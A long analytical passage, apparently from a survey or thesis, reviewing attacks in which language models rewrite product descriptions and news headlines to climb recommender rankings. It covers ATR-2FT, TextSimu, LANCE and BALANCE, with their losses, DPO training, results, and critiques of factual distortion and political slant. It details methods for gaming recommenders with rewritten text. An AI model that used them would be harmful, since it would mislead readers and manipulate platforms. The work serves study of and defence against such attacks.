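Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, avoided the search for each item by training a language model to write descriptions that rank well. Their main method, ATR-2FT, fine-tunes a small model in two phases. In the first phase, the model learns the style of the shop from all its product descriptions. In the second, it trains on the sum of two losses,

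L = L(text) + λ · L(promotion),

where L(text) is the usual loss for predicting words and λ sets the weight of the promotion loss. The promotion loss is

L(promotion) = Σ max(s_max(u) − s(u, i) + γ, 0), with the sum running over a sample of users u and target items i.

Here s(u, i) is the target's score for user u, s_max(u) is the highest score any item has for that user, and γ is a small margin, set to 0.01. The loss reaches zero once the target outscores the user's previous top item by this margin. Oh and colleagues preferred this to simply maximising the score, because otherwise the model would keep promoting items already at the top.

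In the toy case with two readers, the article originally scores 0.70 with reader A, whose highest score is the rival's 0.75, so A adds 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.06 to the loss. The article already ranks first with reader B at 0.55, so B adds only the margin of 0.01. The program updates each reader's maximum only once per pass through the data, so it compares the rewritten article's scores with the old maximums. The article's score with A rises to 0.80, above the old maximum of 0.75, so A adds nothing. Its score with B falls to 0.50, below the old maximum of 0.55, so B adds 0.06. The total loss drops from 0.07 to 0.06, a slight improvement, even though the article has gained one reader and lost the other.

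The loss also has the same slope whether the target article ranks second or twenty-thousandth, which matters for long lists. With dot-product scores, it pushes the article's vector towards the sum of the vectors of all sampled readers for whom the article isn't yet first by the required margin. For an ordinary article, that includes nearly all sampled readers, so the loss mostly raises the article's average score and gives no extra weight to readers for whom the article is already near the top.

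ATR-2FT needs access to the recommender's vectors because neural networks are trained by making small changes to their parameters that reduce the loss, and a written word can't change by a small amount. In its second phase, ATR-2FT therefore generates no text. It inserts the language model's own vector for the item's text into the recommender's scoring function and adjusts the language model to raise the score. The attacker needs the recommender's user vectors and scoring function, and must be able to compute gradients through them. The hope is that a model whose vectors score well will also write text that scores well. The loss doesn't measure whether this happens, and in the experiments a separate encoder, SBERT, turned the finished text into vectors.

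An attacker without this access can train a surrogate model. This version of the attack needs fake users, although Oh and colleagues present their attack as more practical than those that need them. In their example, the attacker creates up to 5,000 fake profiles with at most 50 interactions each and collects the recommendations or scores they receive. The attacker must also know whether the recommender predicts the next item in a sequence or works from ratings. For sequential recommenders the surrogate was UniSRec, so when UniSRec was also the victim, the surrogate matched the victim's design exactly.

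In the main test, the attacks tried to promote 1% of the books in an Amazon dataset on four recommenders. The table gives the targets' average rank, where a lower number is better for the attacker. For ATR-2FT, the results use text generated by OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model.

| | HybridMF | AMR | UniSRec | FDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 542.5 | 549.0 | 552.1 | 550.4 |
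| ATR-2FT with full access | 366.0 | 497.1 | 394.8 | 514.7 |
| ATR-2FT with a surrogate | 385.0 | 529.2 | 456.5 | 540.1 |
| ATR-ICL | 536.1 | 526.1 | 433.0 | 534.9 |

The lists probably held about 1,100 books, since randomly chosen items should start near the middle. With full access, the attack moved its targets up by 3% to 16% of the list. Most of this gain came from the promotion loss. On HybridMF, a model that had gone through only the first phase slightly worsened the average rank, to 550.5, while one that had gone through only the second improved it to 398.0. Similar attacks worked on electronics and films.

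ATR-ICL, the last row, uses in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Oh and colleagues gave Llama-2 a few rewrites by ATR-2FT and asked it to rewrite a new description in the same way. By average rank, this version did better than ATR-2FT with a surrogate on three of the four recommenders, although Oh and colleagues describe it as weaker.

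FDSA was the hardest to manipulate, which Oh and colleagues attribute to its reliance on item IDs. News recommenders can't rely on item IDs, so one might expect ATR to work even better against them.

Five people judged the quality of the writing. Each read 20 sets of three descriptions (the original, ATR-2FT's version and one by GPT-2, an older language model) and picked the most realistic in each set. They chose ATR-2FT's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If they always picked one, they chose the original the other 59 times. Nobody asked them whether the rewrites were accurate. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some contained invented details. In one example, Llama-2 assumed that a book's author was also its main character. They argue that this matters less to an attacker whose main aim is a higher rank. Such errors would matter more to an attacker on news who wants to keep the facts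 of a story intact.

### Imitating what is popular

TextSimu requires the least knowledge of the recommender. In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can see which products are popular and can get limited feedback on what the system recommends. TextSimu finds the popular product whose text is most similar to the target's and uses it as an example to imitate. It then collects the 50 most similar popular products, builds a network linking words that occur next to each other in their descriptions, and extracts the 20 most central words. A language model removes any that are too general.

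Next, several copies of a language model, each with a different persona, rewrite the target's description to resemble the model text and include the keywords. Another prompt merges their versions into one. The attacker submits it, checks whether the system recommends the product more often, and reports this to the personas, which propose further changes in turn. The process ends when the result is good enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

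Wang and colleagues tested TextSimu on Amazon beauty products, musical instruments and office supplies, with four recommenders that rely on text instead of item IDs. TextSimu beat both older methods, ATR-2FT and TextRecAttack, in all twelve combinations of product category and recommender. The hit ratio measures how often targets appeared in users' top 50. On beauty products with the recommender MoRec, it was 0.028 for TextSimu, 0.009 for ATR-2FT and 0.005 for TextRecAttack. With Recformer, which depends more heavily on text, the hit ratios were 0.074, 0.059 and 0.029.

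The same comparison includes TextFooler, apparently in its original form, without the goal of raising exposure. It scored 0.0004 on MoRec, less than a tenth of TextRecAttack's score. TextRecAttack also swaps words, but it keeps the versions that the recommender favours. Knowing what the recommender responds to therefore seems to matter more than rewriting skill. However, Wang and colleagues add the rewritten descriptions to the recommenders' training data, whereas the two older methods attack models that are already trained. If TextSimu needs this step, a news attacker would again have to wait for the platform to retrain.

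The imitation also changes the facts. In a worked example, Wang and colleagues start with an ordinary lavender soap and a description of an expensive French one. The final text presents the ordinary soap as handcrafted and refined by "a precise quad-milling process", but neither claim is in its original description. They conclude that the rewrite preserved the core information. By that standard, an attacker could add a scandal from a more popular story to a report on a local election and still be said to have preserved the report's core information.

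Zhao and colleagues give a different reason why imitation should fail on news: popular topics change too quickly. They tested a simplified version, without the keywords, personas or feedback. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 each rewrote the target articles with and without popular stories from the same category as a guide. None of these rewrites had a better average rank than the original articles, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the popular stories did not help. But their figures show a small benefit. The guided rewrites had a better average rank than the unguided ones in eight of nine comparisons, and their success rate was never lower and sometimes four percentage points higher. Nobody has compared today's popular stories with last week's as a guide, so the idea that outdated stories weaken the attack remains a plausible guess.

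Later work on products has moved away from relying on text alone. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, includes among its examples of textual attacks adding a sentence that calls the product the most popular choice among customers. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* criticises earlier rewriting methods for distorting the text's meaning, so its own method aims for a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new titles. In its tests on very unpopular products, the older word and character edits alone never raised the targets' hit ratio in the top 50 above 0.13%, and on beauty products TextFooler halved it, from 0.032% to 0.016%.

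### ATR on news

ATR is the only one of the three methods that researchers have adapted to standard news recommenders and tested in something like its full form. Zhao and colleagues took the news encoder out of each recommender and trained OPT-350M to produce vectors that match the encoder's. Chen and colleagues, who repeated the adaptation in 2026, write this step as minimising the average of

‖A(g(x)) − e(x)‖²

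over the training articles x. Here g(x) is the language model's vector for an article, e(x) is the news encoder's vector, and A is a learned mapping from one to the other. The promotion loss then uses A(g(x)) to compute the article's score.

Adapting the attack to news also makes the task harder. In the shop experiments, the promotion loss covers the same products that the attacker wants to sell. Both news studies instead trained on 3,000 older articles and tested on 300 later ones. This is more realistic for news, but the model has to generalize to articles it did not see in training.

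| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR, Zhao and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average places gained, Zhao and colleagues | 397 | −212 | −202 |
| BSR, Chen and colleagues | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| Average places gained, Chen and colleagues | 1,215 | 1,789 | 672 |

In Zhao and colleagues' test, BSR is the share of target articles whose average rank improved. If a rewrite were as likely to help as to hurt, the BSR for 300 articles would fall between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases. All three reported values are in that range. Even on NAML, the gain of 397 places is about 1% of a list of roughly 42,000 articles. The rewrites were also less natural than the originals, with a perplexity of 179.7 compared with 144.3 on NAML, and 323.9 compared with 257.1 on NRMS. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the promotion loss, which favors rank over writing quality.

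They suspect that ATR-2FT failed on NRMS and LSTUR because the only article text these recommenders encode is the title. This certainly removes much of what made the attack work on product recommenders, where Oh and colleagues could rewrite up to 100 words of description per product, about nine times the length of an average MIND headline.

But a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ATR-2FT could rewrite only titles, yet it still raised articles' rankings on all three recommenders, most of all on NRMS, where it had previously lowered them. Chen and colleagues built their recommenders differently and used a newer and much larger language model, Gemma 4 E4B, to rewrite the titles. They also count BSR over pairs of readers and articles, so only the direction of the BSR results is comparable. The better language model seems the most likely reason for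 the improvement, because OPT-350M's headlines were so unnatural, but no one has tested both models on the same recommender.

Even the stronger version, ATR-2FT, did poorly on the measure that matters most, the number of target articles in readers' top 50. In Chen and colleagues' test, simply prompting a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, put more targets there on all three recommenders. On NRMS, the average reader's top 50 contained 0.395 targets after plain prompting and 0.337 after ATR-2FT, although ATR-2FT gave the targets a better average rank. A training loss that mainly raises the average score could produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues, however, found the reverse on NRMS, where ATR-2FT made the average rank worse but raised the number of targets in the top 50 from 0.11 to 0.17.

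## How does a language model learn to rewrite a story so that it ranks higher?

ATR-2FT trains its language model on vectors, while LANCE, the attack that Zhao and colleagues designed for news, trains its own on finished text. One language model writes many versions of old stories, the recommender ranks them, and a second language model learns from the results which kinds of text rank higher.

### Fourteen versions of each story

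The first model, which Zhao and colleagues call the explorer, is GPT-4o. It receives an article's title and abstract, with instructions to keep the core information. It writes one version for each of five styles (narrative, persuasive, journalistic, humorous and conversational), three sentiments (positive, negative and neutral) and six personas, which range from objective to opinionated. That makes 14 versions per article, or 42,000 for the 3,000 articles in the exploration set.

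A filter then sorts the versions by what they do to the article's rank. A version s of the original text t counts as a success with reader u if

R(s, u) < K and R(t, u) > K,

where R is again the rank and K is a cutoff. Chen and colleagues set K to 50 when they rebuilt the attack in 2026. Zhao and colleagues justify the cutoff with two articles that both gain 40 places, one climbing from 100 to 60 and the other from 50 to 10. A reader who looks only at the first 50 stories never sees the first article. (The second doesn't quite satisfy the printed rule if K is 50, since it starts at 50 and not below it.)

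The text describes failures as versions that do not improve the article's rank. The printed condition is the reverse:

R(s, u) < R(t, u).

Since low numbers are better, the formula describes a version that ranks higher than the original. Zhao repeats it in the thesis. If the program followed the formula, it would also count every success as a failure, because a version that enters the top K from outside has improved. The second model would then learn by comparing successes with other improvements, and its training data would include no examples of wording that makes a story rank lower. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of this kind of training data, explains that inconsistent labels can push a model towards worse responses. LANCE's results are good enough to suggest that the formula is a misprint and not a bug in the program. The condition was presumably meant to be R(s, u) ≥ R(t,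 u).

On that reading, a version that climbs from rank 20,000 to rank 5,000 is neither a success nor a failure, and the filter discards it. LANCE learns only from successes that reach the top of some user's list, whereas ATR-2FT's loss mostly raises an article's average score.

An article's rank depends on the reader. In the toy case with two readers, the same rewrite gained reader A and lost reader B. Zhao and colleagues are very unlikely to have used the average rank across all readers, because a typical article's average rank is about 21,000 in a list of roughly 42,000, and almost no article would average under 50. So the filter must work reader by reader. The paper doesn't explain which readers supply the feedback, what happens when they disagree, or how many versions survive the filter, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess.

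### Learning from pairs

The second model, the reflector, is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. For each original article, it trains on pairs of one successful rewrite, s⁺, and one failed rewrite, s⁻. It learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler way to train language models on human preferences. Here the recommender's ranks replace human judgments.

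The older approach has two stages. It first trains a separate model to predict a reward r for each text, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

The reference model is the language model before this training, and β sets how strongly the training penalises moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about this objective. If p is the probability that a model assigns to a text, the best possible model satisfies

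p(s|t) = p_ref(s|t) · exp(r(s)/β) / Z(t),

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(s) = β log [p(s|t) / p_ref(s|t)] + β log Z(t).

Z(t) is practically impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But it is the same for all rewrites of one article, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The method assumes that the chance of preferring s⁺ to s⁻ is σ(r(s⁺) − r(s⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss for one pair is then

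L = −log σ( β log [p(s⁺|t) / p_ref(s⁺|t)] − β log [p(s⁻|t) / p_ref(s⁻|t)] ).

The formula no longer includes a reward model or the recommender, which was used only to determine which rewrite is s⁺ and which is s⁻.

Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, the reflector and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the successful rewrite is +2 and that of the failed one is −1. The reflector is now about 7.4 times as likely as before to write the first and about 0.37 times as likely to write the second. The difference is 3, which β reduces to 0.3, and the loss is

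−log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554.

The next training step still raises the probability of the first rewrite and lowers that of the second, but with a weight of σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start. If the reflector ranks a pair in the wrong order, that pair gets a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without these weights the language model can degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.554, even though the successful rewrite would have become less likely than before. Training can therefore lower the loss while teaching the reflector mainly what to avoid. The size of the climb has no effect either, since moves from rank 60 to 40 and from rank 20,000 to 40 each count as one success.

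LANCE gets its pairs from a different source than the original method does. Rafailov and colleagues draw both texts from the reference model itself. If the pairs come from elsewhere, they advise first training the reference model on the preferred texts, so that it is more likely to produce that kind of writing. Zhao and colleagues take their pairs from GPT-4o, and their reference model is Llama as it was before preference training. They train for three passes over the data with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves Llama's own parameters unchanged. The trained reflector can then rewrite any new article in one step, without using the ranks again.

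### How far the stories climb

Zhao and colleagues trained the recommenders on MIND clicks from 9 to 14 November 2019 and used clicks from 15 November as test data. The 3,000 exploration articles came from the training days and the 300 targets from the test day. Each set contains equal numbers of articles from the bottom, middle and top fifths by popularity, measured by how often an article appears.

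In the table, each cell gives the boost success rate (BSR), followed by the targets' average rank.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | – / 21,001 | – / 20,970 | – / 20,811 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | 0.45 / 21,828 | 0.44 / 22,153 | 0.45 / 21,674 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on recommendation data | 0.45 / 21,742 | 0.46 / 21,972 | 0.45 / 21,806 |
| LANCE with Llama as explorer | 0.56 / 19,846 | 0.52 / 20,737 | 0.60 / 18,732 |
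| LANCE | 0.69 / 18,125 | 0.56 / 18,677 | 0.57 / 19,375 |

LANCE's targets gained 2,876 places on average on NAML, 2,293 on NRMS and 1,436 on LSTUR. These gains equal between 3% and 7% of the list, so the average target still ranks far down. (The paper lists 2,479 for NAML, which is the difference from ATR-2FT's result, although the caption describes a comparison with the original articles.)

The right baseline is Llama with only a prompt, which lowered the rank of more than half the articles. After training on the pairs, its rewrites usually raised an article's rank, and their average rank improved by about 3,700 places on NAML, 3,500 on NRMS and 2,300 on LSTUR. If rewrites were as likely to help as to hurt, the BSR would rarely exceed about 0.56. The result on NAML is clearly better than that, while those on NRMS and LSTUR are borderline.

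The third row of the table helps explain why. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on news recommendation data without showing it which rewrites had worked, and it did hardly better than the untrained model, so a lack of domain knowledge was evidently not the problem. Nobody trained a reflector to imitate only the successful rewrites, so it is unclear how much the failed ones, and therefore DPO, contribute.

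*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) found a similar gap between asking a model and training it on outcomes, which in this study were human clicks. It used pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on random groups of visitors. An 8-billion-parameter model picked the headline with more clicks in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs when simply asked, and in 86.5% after training on earlier click counts. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, reached 72.1% without such training. The untrained small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks. These results may apply only partly to news recommenders, because on MIND, where the task was to predict the clicks of a reader with a known history, training worked only as well as asking.

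### GPT-4o or Llama as the explorer

Zhao and colleagues also ran LANCE with Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4o, so that the attack would not need a commercial model. This version did worse on NAML and NRMS but better on LSTUR, where it gained 2,079 places, compared with 1,436 for the GPT-4o version.

Training on Llama's own rewrites worked better than training on GPT-4o's only for LSTUR. The advantage there on BSR is three points, or nine articles out of 300, and it is unclear why LSTUR differs. Llama's rewrites might have been expected to work better for every recommender, because they are roughly what *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls on-policy data, meaning text from the model in training or a recent copy of it. That is closer to what Rafailov and colleagues had in mind. The results on NAML and NRMS suggest that GPT-4o's rewrites made up for not coming from Llama, perhaps because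 they were more varied or because the successful ones were better.

LSTUR was also the weakest of the three recommenders in this experiment. Its AUC was 60.4, compared with 68.5 for NAML and 66.4 for NRMS. But the three differed by less than a point when Microsoft's researchers compared them on the full MIND dataset. This version of LSTUR was probably not working well, so results that appear only on LSTUR are less trustworthy.

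### A second team gets similar results

Chen and colleagues appear to have published the only re-run of LANCE so far, which they did because they needed a strong attack to test their defence. They kept GPT-4o as the explorer and the same β, used Gemma 4 E4B as the reflector, and let the attacker change only the title. The table compares the average number of places gained.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
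|---|---|---|---|
| LANCE, Zhao and colleagues | 2,876 | 2,293 | 1,436 |
| LANCE, Chen and colleagues | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompt only, Chen and colleagues | −98 | 196 | −384 |

The results on NRMS are almost the same, even though the two teams used different language models and built the recommender differently. The gain on NAML halved. Much of NAML's apparent weakness in the original study is therefore probably due to the abstract, which only Zhao and colleagues' attacker could rewrite.

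LANCE's BSR, which Chen and colleagues count differently, was 0.571 on NAML, 0.614 on NRMS and 0.566 on LSTUR, compared with 0.503, 0.511 and 0.506 for prompting the larger Gemma 4 31B. So newer models no longer do much harm when they rewrite a headline without feedback, but they don't reliably help either. LANCE's filter selects rewrites that enter the top 50, yet on NRMS and LSTUR LANCE put fewer targets there than plain prompting did. Because the prompted model was larger, this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

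### Attacking a recommender it has never queried

To see how well the attack transfers, Zhao and colleagues trained a reflector on each recommender and used it against the other two. The table gives the average number of places gained. They trained the last reflector on rewrites from all three recommenders.

| Reflector trained on | Tested on NAML | Tested on NRMS | Tested on LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
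| NAML | 2,876 | 777 | 1,395 |
| NRMS | 483 | 2,293 | 1,111 |
| LSTUR | 983 | 408 | 1,436 |
| All three | 1,060 | 796 | 1,522 |

Every reflector improved the average rank on every recommender. But on NAML and NRMS, reflectors trained on a different recommender achieved only 17% to 34% of the gain of one trained on the same recommender. The BSR in these four cases was 0.52, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.58, and only the last is clearly better than chance. On LSTUR, it made little difference which recommender the reflector was trained on.

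The transfer looks better when compared with Llama given only a prompt. On NRMS, for instance, prompted rewrites had an average rank of 22,153, and those of the reflector trained on NAML had 20,193, so training on NAML still brought more than half of the improvement that training on NRMS did. The reflector plausibly learns both general techniques, such as avoiding phrases that all three recommenders rank low, and techniques that exploit one particular recommender. The general techniques should transfer best between systems as similar as these three.

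Zhao and colleagues say that the reflector trained on all three together did worse on NAML than the one trained on LSTUR. They suspect that the NRMS data hurt its performance, because NRMS picks out key words and may respond to meaning more than to style. But it did worse only on BSR, where it scored 0.56 against 0.58. Its average rank was slightly better and it put more targets into readers' top 50, so it may not have been worse overall.

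### Why would bad news rank higher?

Zhao and colleagues also studied which kinds of rewriting work. They collected the explorer-style versions of the target articles, asked GPT-4o to label each one as positive, negative or neutral, and counted how many had improved the rank. Every style, sentiment and persona produced some versions that ranked higher, but negative and neutral versions did so more often than positive ones on all three recommenders.

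Their explanation is that negative news makes readers curious, so it gets more clicks and ranks higher, while positive news lacks urgency and gets fewer clicks, comments and shares. This cannot explain the experiment's results, because the recommender had finished training and no reader saw the rewritten stories. These recommenders also don't take comments or shares as input. If readers' curiosity plays a part, it must have done so earlier, when people clicked on other headlines in November 2019 and the recommender learned from those clicks to score certain wording higher.

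Each link in that longer chain has some support. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 randomised trials on Upworthy and found that negative words in headlines attract clicks. *Do you MIND?* (2023) supports the step from clicks to scores, reporting that neural recommenders trained on MIND largely reflect the kinds of clicks in the data. *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems* (2022) looked at sentiment directly and found that its readers slightly preferred negative articles and that all the recommenders it tested tended to suggest them.

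Studies differ somewhat on how strongly recommenders inherit this preference. In that study, the recommendations were marginally less negative than the readers' own choices in seven of eight cases. *Removing AI's sentiment manipulation of personalized news delivery* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes models that amplify the sentiment bias in their users' data. Either effect would be enough for negative rewrites to gain some advantage in ranking. By the same argument, positive rewrites would rank higher on a platform whose readers prefer cheerful stories, because the recommender learns the preference from their clicks.

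This account doesn't fit neutral rewrites well, because they should not arouse much curiosity. Zhao and colleagues explain them separately, saying that factual text is easier for a recommender to classify. Another possible explanation is that most news headlines are already fairly neutral, so a neutral version probably changes less of the original, and small changes are safer when rewriting does more harm than good on average. The paper does not compare versions that differ equally from the original, which would separate the effect of sentiment from the effect of how much the text changed.

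The comparison is also open to doubt because the chart shows the number of successes, not the share of each kind that succeeded. Positive, negative and neutral versions should be about equally common where those tones were requested. Among the styles and personas, though, GPT-4o may have written more neutral text than positive text, which would give neutral versions more chances to succeed.

### Is it still the same story?

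The attack is supposed to keep the original meaning, but the example at the start of Zhao and colleagues' paper does so only loosely. A headline on a study that suggests moderate coffee consumption may benefit heart health becomes "New Discovery: Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" The topic is the same, but the new headline leaves out "moderate", "suggests" and "may", and so loses most of the original's accuracy.

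Automatic measures cannot show whether LANCE's rewrites do this regularly. On NAML, the rewrites scored 0.120 on BLEU, 0.328 on ROUGE-L and 0.649 on BERTScore; on NRMS, they scored 0.075, 0.401 and 0.649. The low BLEU and ROUGE-L scores show only that LANCE rewrites heavily. BERTScore comes closer to measuring meaning, but every method in the comparison scored between 0.634 and 0.698. Zhao and colleagues don't report a BERTScore for an unrelated article from the same category, so it is unclear whether 0.649 is high.

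The rewrites read smoothly, with a perplexity of 79.6 on NAML (144.3 for the originals) and 195.8 on NRMS (257.1 for the originals). Llama's prompted rewrites had similar perplexity, so the fluency comes from the language model rather than the attack.

For a more direct check, Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 target articles and asked GPT-4o which of three candidates best preserved each article's meaning: LANCE's rewrite, ATR-2FT's rewrite, or a random article from the same category. GPT-4o judged each article five times, with the candidates in random order, and the candidate with the most votes won a point. LANCE won the most points.

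No human took part in what the paper calls a simulated user study. LANCE's rewrite was compared only with an unrelated story and one of OPT-350M's unnatural rewrites, and one of the three had to win. A version that changed "may benefit" to "can save" could therefore have won easily. GPT-4o also wrote the examples LANCE learned from, so as the judge it may have favoured text that resembles its own. The similarity scores do not clearly support its judgments either, since on NRMS, ATR-2FT's headlines were slightly closer to the originals than LANCE's, with a BERTScore of 0.657 and a ROUGE-L of 0.411.

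Chen and colleagues give the reflector stricter instructions to preserve quantities, attribution and the degree of certainty. But they score all of its rewrites, including any that break these rules. In both studies, some of the rise in ranking may therefore come from headlines that overstate the story. A fair test would have people check each rewrite against its original, fact by fact, and then measure the gain only for the faithful ones.

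The attack hardly changes the recommender's overall accuracy. AUC fell by at most 0.117%, from 68.49 to 68.41 on NAML. Zhao and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the attack is hard to notice, but it is weak evidence. The attack altered 300 of about 42,000 articles, and AUC is an average over all test visits, including those in which no target appeared. Almost any change to so few articles, clumsy or subtle, would have left AUC about the same.

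## What happens when political slant is part of the attack?

LANCE learns only from ranks, so a rewrite counts as a success even if it turns a left-leaning story into a right-leaning one. Zhao illustrates this with headlines about a tax plan, which range from "Progressive Tax Reform Targets Wealth Disparity" to "New Tax Hike Threatens Economic Growth, Critics Warn". A second attack in Zhao's thesis, BALANCE, is meant to raise an article's rank while keeping its political slant (its label as left, center or right). Zhao reasons that a platform could more easily catch a rewrite that changes sides, and that readers who shared the original's view would be less likely to click on it.

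### How recommenders treat slanted articles when nobody attacks

Slant would affect an attack most directly if recommenders responded to it, and some evidence suggests that text-based ones do. In *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems*, Alam, Iana and colleagues studied 4,557 German articles about refugees and migration from 39 outlets, some far left or far right. A classifier labelled each article as for (+1) or against (−1) on five questions, such as whether Germany should take in refugees. In an online study, 1,417 people chose articles to read from six previews, four times each. The team then compared the articles people had read with the top five suggestions from four recommenders.

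Three of the recommenders suggest articles whose text resembles what the reader has already read. TF-IDF compares weighted word counts, Word2vec compares averaged word vectors, and the Transformer model compares sentence vectors. The fourth, RippleNet, uses links between the people, places and organisations that the articles mention, rather than the wording. The table gives the average stance on whether Germany should take in refugees, where a negative number means against.

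| | Average stance |
|---|---|
| All articles | −0.070 |
| Articles that people chose | −0.117 |
| Suggestions by TF-IDF | −0.167 |
| Suggestions by Word2vec | −0.178 |
| Suggestions by Transformer | −0.157 |
| Suggestions by RippleNet | −0.095 |

The text-based recommenders' suggestions were more slanted against refugees than their readers were, and RippleNet's were less so. TF-IDF's suggestions had the same slant as the reader's history for 611 people and the opposite slant for 342. For RippleNet, the split was 495 to 448. Alam and colleagues conclude that text-based recommenders amplify readers' opinions.

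The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. About 85% of the choices came from lists that the text-based recommenders had produced, so the reading histories were already skewed toward the articles those recommenders tend to select. When the team kept only choices from random lists, the three text-based models predicted clicks no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.474 and 0.515. Only the Transformer's suggestions still correlated with the reader's stance on most of the questions. The classifier also had no neutral option, so it labeled every balanced report as for or against, and the team had not yet had people check its labels.

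American research suggests something similar. A team including Culotta, Shapiro and Bilgic collected more than 900,000 articles from 41 sources, labelled them by topic and partisan lean, and simulated different ways of recommending them. According to *Bias in the Bubble*, Illinois Institute of Technology's description of the research, recommenders that work from article text pick up the partisan language on a topic and recommend the most polarising topics too often.

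*The Influence of Media Bias on News Recommender Systems* (Ruan, 2023), a plan for a doctoral project, noted that there was little direct research on how media bias affects recommenders. The finished thesis, *Exploring Media Bias in News Recommender Systems* (Ruan, 2024), examines how algorithms respond to biased articles in a reader's history and what happens in the long run. In simulations of this kind, leading news recommenders were sensitive to such articles, and the share of biased news they suggested changed over time. Bias here means one-sided reporting, whichever side it favours, so the result doesn't show whether left or right gains. Ruan also worked on automatically rewriting sentences to make them more objective, the same technique the attack uses for the opposite purpose.

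If recommenders respond to partisan language, a slanted headline should rank higher for readers who have clicked on similar wording and lower for readers who have clicked on the other side's wording. Whether an attacker should keep, soften or reverse an article's slant would then depend on the mix of readers. BALANCE, which was not designed to compare these options, keeps the original slant because Zhao expects this to make the attack harder to notice.

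### Earlier work on writing slanted news

Language models could already produce slanted news before anyone used them to attack rankings. In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) imagined an attacker who controls what a news aggregator shows and wants to change its readers' politics. They used a classifier to rate 139,668 articles from 15 American news sources on a scale of −42 (left) to +42 (right). They then trained one copy of GPT-2 on the left-leaning articles and another on the right-leaning ones, and each copy could continue a real story with its own slant. They also trained GROVER, a model that writes a whole article to fit a given headline, author, date and outlet.

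Gupta and colleagues asked 80 people to pick the human-written excerpt from pairs of one human and one machine text, and the participants chose wrongly nearly half the time. But the machine texts contained false information. One continuation of a report on farm workers included an invented reference to 25 countries with "green cards". The researchers told participants to ignore accuracy, whereas a rewriting attack is supposed to keep the story intact.

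They also used the same classifier to label the training articles and to rate the results. BALANCE seems to have the same weakness.

### Does a higher rank cost an article its slant?

Zhao writes the new goal as the old inequality with a condition attached. The attacker looks for a text t′ such that

R(t′, u) < R(t, u) and M(t′) = M(t),

where M is the label that a slant detector assigns. The detector is PoliticalBiasBERT, a BERT model trained on 34,737 articles that people had labelled as left, center or right.

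In a pilot study, Zhao tested whether improving an article's rank conflicts with keeping its slant. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o each rewrote 300 articles with instructions to do both, once with only the instructions and once with examples of rewrites that had succeeded. Among the rewrites that improved an article's average rank on NAML, more changed the slant than kept it, on both MIND-small and the full dataset, MIND-large. The one exception was Llama with examples on MIND-small. Zhao concludes that improving an article's rank tends to change its slant, and that keeping the slant limits how far the article can rise.

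The pilot doesn't support this conclusion, because it leaves out the rewrites that failed to improve the rank. The main experiment counts all rewrites. In it, Llama with only instructions kept the slant of title and abstract in 41.2% of cases, according to the detector's labels. Changed labels therefore outnumbered kept ones by 1.43 to 1 across all rewrites, whatever their rank, so most successful rewrites would be expected to have changed labels even if rank and slant were unrelated. The exception fits this explanation too, because Llama with examples kept the slant in 48.9% of cases on MIND-small, which should make the two groups almost equal in size.

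LANCE offers another test, because it trains Llama for rank alone. If raising an article's rank conflicts with keeping the slant, LANCE should keep the slant less often than Llama given only instructions. The result depends on which text the detector reads. LANCE kept the slant less often in five of six comparisons when the detector read the title and abstract, but more often in five of six when it read only the title.

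### Two specialists and a small set of double successes

BALANCE starts with the same kinds of rewrites as LANCE and adds a left, a center and a right version of each article. Llama 3.1 8B writes all of these texts, and BALANCE then sorts them into three sets of training pairs. K is again the rank cutoff, which is 50 in Zhao's examples.

| Training data | Preferred version | Rejected version |
|---|---|---|
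| Rank data | enters the top K | stays outside the top K |
| Slant data | keeps the original's label | gets a different label |
| Combined data | enters the top K and keeps the label | stays outside the top K and gets a different label |

The rule for rejected versions in the rank data makes more sense than the one printed for LANCE, which was reversed. The rank data rule is also strict, since a version that climbs from rank 20,000 to rank 51 counts as a failure.

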